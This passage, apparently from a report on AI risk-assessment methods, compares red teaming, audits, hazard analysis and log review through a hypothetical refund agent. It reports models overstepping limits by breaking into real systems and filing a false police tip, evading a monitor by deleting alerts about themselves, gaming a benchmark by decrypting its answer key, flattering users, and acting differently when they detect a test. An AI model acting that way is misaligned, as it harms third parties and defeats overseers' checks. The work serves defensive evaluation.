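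The update had passed several kinds of test. According to OpenAI's later account of the failure, its pre-release offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare a small number of users given the new version with people who still have the old one, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers tried the update by hand, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for flattery and had no specific test for it, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

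Users noticed the flattery soon after the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix, then withdrew the update. It promised to revise its training methods, expand its tests and let more users try new versions before release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI also concluded that problems with a model's personality need testing in the same way as any safety risk.

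The A/B test was a small release to real users, but it missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, because a thief who received $90 would count as a satisfied customer.

Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. That seems right, though a company can't cancel a release every time someone has a vague misgiving. OpenAI could have spent a day following this one up, for example by showing the model a hundred bad business plans and reading its replies.

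OpenAI reports that in some cases memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, made ChatGPT's flattery worse. A tester who opens a new account for each conversation won't see this effect.

### Searching old logs

The shop can also review logs of its agent's past actions to find faults. The reviewer first decides what a fault would look like in the log, such as several refunds to one bank account or a payment made without opening an order. Software then searches for that pattern, a person reads the matches, and the shop contacts anyone affected. If an engineer spends half a day writing the searches at $120 an hour and the clerk spends five minutes on each of 50 flagged cases, the first review costs about $590. Repeating it each month costs about $110 for the clerk's time.

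In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and by the end of the second had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. Spending fifteen minutes reading each run would have taken more than 35,000 hours and cost $4.2 million at $120 an hour, so software had to do most of the searching.

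The quick search missed a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic reported that it had overlooked the set of transcripts containing this incident, which it discovered in August while collecting material for METR's investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

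A third review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered less severe behaviour on real websites. It sorted the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

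Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but didn't know an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them in October. They called the delay unacceptable.

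The problems had gone unnoticed for months:

| Problem | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| The earliest of the incidents reported in July | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About three months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

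Two of the three organisations whose break-ins are described in the July report hadn't detected them when Anthropic made contact, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. A company therefore can't assume from a lack of complaints that its system is harmless.

Understanding an incident can take much longer than finding it. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence changed. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even when the changes made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing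 the task.

Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after the event to catch such behaviour. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Log reviews are safer when reviewers first search for what a system did, such as the web addresses it contacted or the payments it made, and read its explanations afterwards.

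Anthropic's usual checks before release hadn't given any warning of misbehaviour this serious, so the company has built new tests from the incidents. In one test, a hacking exercise can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another change, a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen and alerts a person.

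All of these methods depend on good records. A column in SC Media recommends that companies hiring outside testers ask for a dated record of each run, including the model, its safeguards, the version of the test environment and what the network actually allowed. Without one, a tester who discovers a faulty set-up months later may not be able to tell which customers it affected. Similarly, if the shop deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of a fraud after 60, it can no longer check what the agent read before paying.

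### Other companies' incidents

Incident databases let a company learn from failures elsewhere. The public AI Incident Database consists largely of press reports, and the OECD runs a similar monitor based on news coverage. Someone from the shop could spend a day searching both for cases involving chatbots, refunds and customer service, and consider whether each relevant failure could happen with the refund agent. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. The shop can check for this problem by reading what its own agent tells customers about the returns policy.

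Incident review costs about $200 per day of office work and requires no access to the model. It is also a good way to improve a checklist, since each case describes how a failure happened instead of just naming it.

These databases are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is, because they contain what somebody noticed and reported, and usually not how often similar systems worked properly. Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap for scams and fraud that use AI-generated content, where many cases are documented but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Press reports also favour strange and embarrassing failures, so a journalist will write about a false murder tip, but probably not about a shop that refuses 2% too many refunds.

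Developers' own reports can fill part of the gap by covering incidents that no outsider could have reported. In one that OpenAI described publicly, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

### When harm comes before discovery

The main objection to learning from use is that people may suffer harm before anyone finds the fault. Users had already received the flattering version of GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it, and Anthropic's models had already broken into real systems when the company searched its logs. A staged release reduces the number of people affected, but that isn't enough if a single failure could be disastrous. OpenAI accepts that some failures are too serious to risk in real use and others too rare to show up there, so it uses automated red teaming to search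 for them beforehand. The shop can recover from a wrong $90 payment, but it can't take back a customer's new address once a violent former partner has read it, so it should test for that leak before launch.

Governments face a larger version of the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act before they understand a risk, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already be widespread.

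People who favour observation reply that some harms are too slow or too thinly spread to show up anywhere else. Suppose all 2,000 of the shop's weekly emails are refund claims, 200 in one dialect and the rest in standard English. The agent refuses 12% of the dialect claims and 10% of the others, although the claims are equally good. The shop would need about 11 weeks of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. By then the agent would have refused about 45 customers who would have got refunds if they had written in standard English.

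But this example supports the reply less than it appears to, because once somebody suspects a bias, the shop can rewrite its old emails in the dialect, give the agent both versions and compare the decisions before any customer is involved. Observation is essential mainly for harms that nobody suspected or that develop as people get used to a system. A clerk who opens every delivery record in the first week may stop after finding three hundred summaries correct. An afternoon's trial with temporary workers is too short to reveal this, so the shop would have to check its logs after three months and count how often the clerk still opens the record.

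## Which method finds which kind of vulnerability

Every method described so far has had successes, but successes on different systems can't be used to rank them. If a red team finds twelve faults in one product and an audit finds three in another, the second product may have had only three. Ranking the methods requires applying several of them to the same system, and few organisations have paid for that.

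### NIST's three layers of testing

NIST did so in 2024, in the pilot of its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications did harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. A TV guide had to discuss a series without spoiling the plot, much as another system might have to protect private information. A meal planner had to suggest meals that fit people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods.

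The pilot used three kinds of test. In model testing, usually one engineer ran a fixed script of three prompts for the TV guide, eight for the meal planner and five for the travel planner. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. Field testers used the applications to plan a meal or a trip of their own.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming event. The scores below draw on the opinions of only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Seven annotators reviewed the results, making 1,582 judgments about 508 conversations (NIST, 2025). At five minutes per judgment, that work would take 132 hours.

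The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. A company that could afford only the fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner almost faultless. The planner scored a perfect 0 for out-of-date information on the five fixed prompts, most of them about a trip to Baltimore, but 3.18 in red teaming and 2.81 in field testing, where people asked about whatever they liked.

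Field testers found the TV guide unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, problems that the red teamers' questionnaire didn't cover. But the field testers' score for spoilers was 0, while annotators who read their conversations scored broken rules at 3.26. Testers who hadn't seen a series may not have recognised spoilers for it. The annotators may also have counted harmless information that the guide wrongly withheld, which NIST treats as a broken rule too.

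The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, though the pilot can't show which is right: users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle single scripted messages badly, or the script may not resemble real use.

NIST warns against using the scores to compare applications. Comparing the methods is risky too, because each kind of test used a different set of questions. Some scores also seem to depend little on the application. For irrelevant information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing, although they used different models for different jobs. The pilot scored conversations without counting distinct faults, so its results don't show how many faults a company would miss by leaving out one kind of test.

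### Four ways to test a medical records system

Software security has better counts of what each method finds. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of testing OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In exploratory testing, 62 students each spent three hours trying whatever attacks they could think of. In scripted testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases based on a published security standard and carried them out by hand. Attack tools sent malformed inputs to the running system, and code scanners searched the source code for suspicious patterns.

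| Technique | Distinct vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Found by no other technique | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by people | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Scripted testing by people | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Automated code scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The numbers of vulnerabilities found per hour come from a separate exercise in which teams of students tried each technique on part of the system. At $120 an hour, each vulnerability would cost $54 to find with exploratory testing, $103 with code scanners, $174 with scripted testing and $218 with attack tools.

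The techniques found different kinds of vulnerability, and 1,003 of the 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities were found by only one technique. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 184 injection flaws, in which software treats an attacker's text as a command. These flaws are the most similar to prompt injection. Only people found failures to log security events. Scripted testing found few vulnerabilities, but they covered more categories than those found by any other technique.

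The attack tools raised 3,412 alerts but found only 23 vulnerabilities. Most of the alerts were false, and the genuine ones reported each vulnerability about 34 times on average. This repetition may explain why an earlier study of the same four techniques, by Austin and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion. On one system, that study reported 71 vulnerabilities an hour for its attack tool and 0.4 for exploratory testers. Elder and colleagues suspect that it counted alerts rather than distinct vulnerabilities. If its tool produced as many repeat alerts as theirs did, the tool's rate would be about two vulnerabilities an hour.

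The student testers also repeated one another's findings. Together they found 185 distinct vulnerabilities in 186 hours, or about one an hour, whereas a single team in the separate exercise found more than two an hour. Hiring a large group of testers is likely to bring a similar drop in distinct findings per hour.

The small overlap probably carries over to AI, because a red team and an auditor examine different things, just as a person attacking a system and a program reading its code do. The advantage of skilled people who explore freely may also carry over, although Elder's attack tools were much cruder than a language model that writes its own attacks.

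Code scanners have no real counterpart for AI models. An engineer can scan the software around the refund agent, but the model's weights contain no readable line about when to pay. Faults in a model are also harder to count. Elder and colleagues counted two problems as separate if developers could fix them independently, whereas retraining a model might remove five faults at once and introduce a sixth. An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but the refund agent might resist the same hostile email nine times and pay on the tenth. The study covered only security flaws in software, so its results don't apply to misunderstandings between people or to harms that develop slowly.

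Comparisons like this are rare because they take so much work. This one took four graduate students a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, on top of the class's work.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have applied both red teaming and a checklist or hazard analysis to the same AI system and counted what each found. The closest is an exercise that followed the ARIA pilot, at a security conference in October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues describe how red teamers attacked office software from four companies and judged how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks was as a guide for their attacks. The exercise could show whether the list helps a red team, but not what someone using only the list would have found, because nobody worked through it separately.

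The table below therefore mixes good evidence with guesses. "Strong" means the method is a sensible first choice for that kind of vulnerability, "partial" means it finds some cases or needs someone to suspect the problem first, and "weak" means it will rarely find one. The word in brackets shows what the rating is based on: a direct comparison of methods or levels of access, one or more documented cases, or reasoning alone.

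| Method | Hostile inputs | Unexpected capabilities | Unintended behaviour in ordinary use | Interaction faults | Slow harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Partial (reasoning) | Weak (reasoning) | Weak (reasoning) | Weak (reasoning) | Partial (reasoning) |
| Benchmark | Partial (reasoning) | Partial (case) | Partial (comparison) | Weak (reasoning) | Partial (reasoning) |
| Hazard analysis | Partial (reasoning) | Weak (reasoning) | Partial (reasoning) | Strong (case) | Partial (reasoning) |
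| Red teaming by people | Strong (comparison) | Partial (case) | Partial (comparison) | Partial (reasoning) | Weak (reasoning) |
| Automated red teaming | Strong (comparison) | Partial (reasoning) | Partial (case) | Weak (reasoning) | Weak (reasoning) |
| Audit with inside access | Partial (case) | Partial (reasoning) | Strong (comparison) | Partial (reasoning) | Partial (reasoning) |
| User trials and staged release | Partial (case) | Partial (case) | Partial (comparison) | Partial (reasoning) | Partial (reasoning) |
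| Log and incident review | Partial (reasoning) | Partial (case) | Strong (case) | Strong (case) | Strong (reasoning) |

Reasoning alone supports 24 of the 40 verdicts, and a comparison supports only six. Log review's strong ratings apply only after the system has been in use, when the harm may already have happened.

### Why the strongest matches work

Whether a hidden sentence fools the refund agent depends on how its model reacts to the exact wording, so somebody has to send the sentence to find out. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, distinguishes the technique an attacker uses, the weakness it exploits and the impact it has. A checklist can identify the weakness, which is that the agent may treat a customer's text as an instruction. A hazard analysis can add the impact, a payment to a stranger. But only an attack can establish which technique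 works. Failed attempts take little time, so a tester can try hundreds of wordings in a day.

Interaction faults are different because each part passes its own test. The red team is unlikely to discover that the clerk misunderstands the agent's summaries, because the shop's test copy has invented orders and a fake payment service but no clerk. The shop could add a clerk to the test, but somebody would first have to realise that the clerk mattered. Drawing a control diagram forces the analyst to include everyone who gives a command. Rismani and colleagues argue that most methods for AI examine single components or single interactions and miss the connections between them. The evidence for this cell is still thin and consists of case studies, since the student experiment that favoured STPA involved neither AI nor a red team.

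Analysts can also use a hazard analysis to prepare for capabilities that it does not discover. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a requirement that safeguards must always match what the deployed model can do. If the model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, the system has to detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. An analyst can write this requirement without knowing which capability will appear next, but someone still has to test the model to find out when one has appeared.

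Finding concealed behaviour requires deeper access to a model because a tester who sees only its outputs has to wait for it to misbehave. A model trained to hide an objective may never misbehave in front of a tester, but its training data and internal activity can still contain traces of the objective. This fits the experiment in which only the teams with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective.

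Some harms are slow to show up because they are spread thinly over many people, and a large enough field test can find these quickly. NIST designed ARIA's field testing to record, over a large number of human interactions, how often they helped or hurt people, and which people. Other harms develop as people change their habits, as when a clerk gradually stops opening delivery records, and these take months to find even with more testers.

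### Whether red teams find the unknown

Hicks and colleagues' workshop concluded that red teaming was weak at identifying unknown risks. By contrast, the US executive order issued a few weeks later, as quoted by Feffer and colleagues, included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws that red teams look for. Mark Przybocki of NIST agreed with the order, telling GovCIO Media that red teaming and field testing can reveal impacts not known beforehand.

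He was giving the reasons for ARIA's design in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so his remark is an expectation, not a result.

Actual discoveries are a better test. At the October 2024 conference, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. But the red teamers worked from six categories of risk that the organisers had taken from an existing list, so they probably found new attacks within known categories.

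*GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had to carry out a simulated break-in without being detected. The model set off an alert, but then found a password-like credential that the testers had left in the logs by mistake. It used the credential to delete the alerts about itself and completed the break-in. OpenAI was testing for evasion, but it hadn't foreseen this method or noticed that it had left the credential in the logs.

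Testers noticed GPT-4o imitating users' voices, a behaviour that OpenAI had no automatic test for, although fraud with cloned voices was already a known risk. Prompt injection may be the best example of a red team discovering a whole category of vulnerability. People found it in 2022, before it had a name, while trying to make early language-model applications ignore their instructions.

So the workshop's claim is too strong if it means that red teams find only what they expect. A narrower claim is still defensible, that they often find new attacks, sometimes find new behaviours and rarely find new categories. Nobody can estimate the rates, because people publish surprising discoveries but seldom report the weeks of testing that produced none. The claim about chronic risks is better supported, since none of these discoveries involved a harm that takes months to develop.

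Teams can improve their chances of finding problems they weren't looking for. In a questionnaire, NIST asked each red teamer whether the attacks had produced any harm outside the assigned scenario. The question takes a minute to answer and gives people a reason to report something odd. Reading what a model did, as well as its score, also helps. Claude Opus 4.6 earned more money than earlier models in a benchmark that simulates a year of running a vending machine business. At one point it promised a customer a refund, then debated whether to pay the $3.50 because "every dollar counts", which would be a fault in a real business but could only help its score on the benchmark.

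### When a model recognises the test

Every method that relies on watching a model's behaviour is less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that the model flagged the question as suspiciously specific, worked out which benchmark it came from, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

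Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Some evidence supports the common worry that a model looks safer than it is when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, showed only a small drop, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% when it didn't.

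Those robot figures show only a correlation, but there is also experimental evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, and inserting reasoning about being tested led to less.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the six models Hsu and Arnesen compared in tests and in real use succeeded less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The test measured whether agents respected warnings. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed this correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a planted trick. *EvalDetectBench* (2026)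 suggests that a model may also behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The error can go either way, so a company can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to its results. It also can't rely on the model to mention the test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's interpretability tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair because the size of the effect is disputed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing written remarks about a test had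 at most a small effect on their answers.

Fixed benchmarks are affected most, especially if their questions and answers are online. Automated tests with simulated tools are also affected. OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from these tools can reveal that a test is a simulation, even if it was built from real conversations. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model could also deliberately underperform. Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises this possibility, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score still proves that the model has it.

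Red teaming for hostile inputs is less affected by the agent suspecting a test. If a shop's refund agent refuses an email because it looks like an attack, it is doing what the shop wants, and a real thief's email would look suspicious too. The result is misleading only if the agent can tell a tester from a thief, for example because all the customers in the test copy of the shop's system have names like "Test User 7".

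Staged releases and log reviews are least affected, since the customers and payments are real. They can still be affected because a model can mistake a real situation for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real companies' systems believing it was an exercise. Checklists and hazard analyses avoid the problem entirely because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

Anthropic tries to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, though it acknowledges that its ways of measuring whether a model recognizes a test are imperfect. The shop can base scenarios on its 300 old emails, then check whether they are realistic enough by comparing how often the agent opens an order before paying a claim in the live logs and in the benchmark. If the agent opens the order 98% of the time in live use but 80% of the time on similar claims in the benchmark,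 the benchmark is a poor guide to the live agent, even if the model's reasoning never mentions a test.

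## Dividing a budget among the methods and deciding when to stop

No single method is good at finding every kind of vulnerability, so most buyers need several, and the order matters. If a red team starts before anyone has read the refund agent's settings, it will spend part of its first day, at $120 an hour, discovering that the agent's login can change delivery addresses. The shop's own engineer could have found this on a settings page.

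### An order for the methods

The people who would suffer the losses, or have to explain them, should first agree on a short list of possible losses and rank them. For the shop, that means deciding whether a leaked address is worse than a month of $90 thefts. They should also write down which findings would delay the launch.

The checklist comes next because it is cheap. The shop should fix any problems it reveals straight away, so that later methods examine the repaired agent. The hazard analysis follows, starting with the worst loss on the list. Mylius shows how to derive a rule from each hazard by inverting it, which gives a tester something definite to try to break. For example, the hazard "a refund is ready for payment although nobody has compared the claim with the delivery record" becomes the rule "no refund goes out until someone has compared the claim with the delivery record".

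Red teaming should then focus on the scenarios that nobody can settle by reading a document or asking the clerk. But about a third of the attack hours should have no assigned scenario, because the analysts could write down only the scenarios they had thought of.

Outside scrutiny is worth paying for when someone else, such as a bank, an insurer or a regulator, has to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". If only the shop relies on the result, a second red teamer may provide a fresh perspective for less money.

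Retests and reviews after release come last, but the shop should set the money aside at the start.

### When to change the order

A new capability is a good reason to test first. If an update lets the refund agent open web links, the checklist and the control diagram are out of date, and nobody knows how the agent will handle a link. A day or two of open-ended testing gives the analysts observations they can use to redraw the diagram.

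A company with two employees and one free week can't follow the whole order. It should complete the list, trace its worst loss through the design and spend an afternoon trying to fool its own agent. After that, a low refund limit, a small first release and complete logs will probably help more than finding another attack, because they limit the damage.

A minor update needs much less. The shop can rerun its 300 old emails and its saved attacks for about $15 and compare the results with last month's. It should go back to the design only if the results have changed, or if the update changes what the agent can do or whom it deals with.

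After an incident, the logs come first, because they may not last and the shop already knows that something went wrong.

### The refund agent with $100,000

The figures in this example are illustrative. The shop has $100,000 for the agent's first year. It buys 600 hours at an average of $150, which allows for a few scarce specialists, and keeps $10,000 for computing and prizes. The flat rate overstates the cost of a clerk's time, so the mixed plan looks more expensive than it would be.

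| Work | Hours if everything goes on red teaming | Hours in the mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on losses and launch conditions | 0 | 10 |
| Checklist and quick repairs | 0 | 20 |
| Hazard analysis | 0 | 80 |
| Setting up the red team | 50 | 20 |
| Attacks by people | 250 | 110 |
| Running automated attacks and checking the scorer | 60 | 60 |
| Sorting and reporting | 170 | 70 |
| Retests | 70 | 70 |
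| Trial with clerks and start of a limited release | 0 | 50 |
| Outside check | 0 | 50 |
| Log and incident review over a year | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **600** | **600** |

In the mixed plan, five people spend two hours agreeing on the losses. Three of them spend half a day on the checklist, and the engineer uses the remaining eight hours for repairs. The hazard analysis takes five two-hour meetings of five people, 20 hours to write up to 80 scenarios, and ten hours to confirm the easy ones. Setting up the red team takes less time than in the other plan because the analysis has already produced most of the threat model.

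The testers spend 70 hours on scenarios from the analysis and 40 hours attacking however they like. The trial with clerks takes 41 hours, including planning, leaving nine hours to check outcomes in the first week of a limited release. Once the agent has handled some real claims, an outside reviewer compares 60 large refunds with their delivery records and rereads a sample of the red team's evidence. The reviewer also writes a statement for the shop's bank. The log reviews take about four hours a month, plus a few hours to set up the searches and read about other companies' failures.

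If the whole $10,000 goes to red teaming, half pays for computing and half for prizes. The mixed plan allocates $4,000 to computing for attacks, $3,000 to prizes and $3,000 to rerunning the tests after release.

To compare the plans, assume that the agent has 30 faults that only an attack can expose, and that every 40 hours of human attack uncovers half of those still hidden. In 110 hours, the mixed plan's testers would find

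30 × (1 − 0.5^(110/40)) ≈ 26

of them. In 250 hours, the other plan's testers would find nearly all 30. The four extra faults require 270 more hours of set-up, attack and sorting, or about $10,000 each. The mixed plan uses the same 270 hours for everything that isn't red teaming.

The plan that spends everything on red teaming would probably miss the clerk's misunderstanding of the agent's summaries, the accountant's failure to report fraud to the clerk, and a slightly higher refusal rate for one dialect. It also leaves nothing for the period after launch, when the developer may update the model.

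The mixed plan would probably miss a few unusual attacks, such as one that takes a long exchange of emails or hides its instructions in a rare file type. A thief might find one in the third month. If the hazard analysis has led the shop to allow each bank account only two refunds a week without a clerk's approval, a thief with one account could take at most $800 in the four weeks before the next log review. The shop can't limit the damage from a leaked address this way, so it should spend a larger share of its 110 attack hours on privacy than privacy's share of the scenarios.

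The mixed plan is a better use of this shop's budget, mainly because the agent's work involves people and payments. The case for spending nearly everything on red teaming is stronger for a public chatbot with no tools and no clerk, whose worst failures come from hostile users.

### No failures in n trials

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) includes when to stop testing among the choices that shape a model's safety but that developers don't have to disclose as decisions. Two simple calculations can inform this choice but not determine it.

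The simpler one applies when a test finds nothing. If the agent fails on a share p of emails, the chance that n independent emails all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

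The shop can use the rule to decide whether more testing is worth the money. Its 300 old emails, if all go well, leave a possible failure rate of 1%. At 2,000 emails a week and $90 per mistake, four weeks of undetected failures would cost

0.01 × 2,000 × 4 × $90 = $7,200

Another 300 emails would halve the bound and save at most $3,600, but recording the right outcomes would take a clerk 25 hours and cost $3,750. Reviewing the payments weekly instead of monthly for the first month would take about 12 extra hours, or $1,800, and cut the possible loss by $5,400. The shop should stop adding emails and pay for the reviews.

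The rule depends on counting trials properly. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, points out that a time-out or a failed delivery doesn't show that the agent resisted. If 40 of 300 hostile emails never reached the agent, n is 260. An agent's statement that it has disclosed private information doesn't prove a leak either, so the tester needs evidence that the information reached someone who shouldn't have it. After a repair, n goes back to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

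Similar emails also count for less. If a test has groups of m related prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the shop's software makes 300 hostile emails from 12 templates, with 25 versions of each and a correlation of 0.1. They give about as much information as 88 independent emails, so the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for published results.

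Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem. A tester who sends a hundred emails, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, not a hundred. Suppose five testers work separately for 22 hours each, which uses up the mixed plan's 110 hours, and all fail. With only five trials, the exact formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

so almost half of such campaigns might still succeed. A clean run on random emails says even less about a thief, who doesn't choose emails at random.

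The rule also fails when some emails are harder than others, because the bound applies to the average email in the test. If only ten of the 300 old emails are in a particular dialect, ten correct decisions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for customers who write in that dialect.

### Estimating what two teams have both missed

The other calculation uses the overlap between what two teams find when they search the same system separately. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

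Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with six in common. The first team has found six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the faults, the first team has found about 40% of the total:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 faults, which leaves an estimated 21 that neither has found.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. An overlap of four would have given 75 faults, and nine would have given 33. People must also agree on when two reports describe the same fault, since merging or splitting a few entries can change the estimate just as much.

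Unequal difficulty usually makes the estimate too low, because both teams find the easy faults. Suppose a system has 20 easy faults and 80 hard ones, and each team finds 80% of the easy faults and 5% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 16 + 4 = 20 faults, and they have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13 ≈ 31 faults in total. The teams together have found 27, so the shop would think only four remained, when there are actually 73.

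When testers adapt to what they learn, an estimate of total faults based on the overlap between two teams' findings can be too low or too high. A tester who finds one way in uses it to look for others, so one shared discovery may lead both teams to the same five faults and make the search look nearly complete. If the second team has read the first team's report, it may avoid everything in it, leaving little overlap and making the estimate much too high. Repairs made between the two searches can also change the total by creating new faults.

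The estimate also leaves out faults that neither team could have found. Two red teams working on a test copy without a clerk will both miss the clerk's misunderstanding, however much their findings overlap. Using two very different methods doesn't solve this. Elder and colleagues tested a medical records system with four techniques, and the findings overlapped so little that the formula would give absurdly high totals.

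Both calculations are therefore more useful for deciding to continue than for deciding to stop. If two teams have few findings in common and didn't avoid each other's work, the shop should keep looking. If they have many in common, it should check whether both teams used the same tricks before stopping.

### What a red team's results can establish

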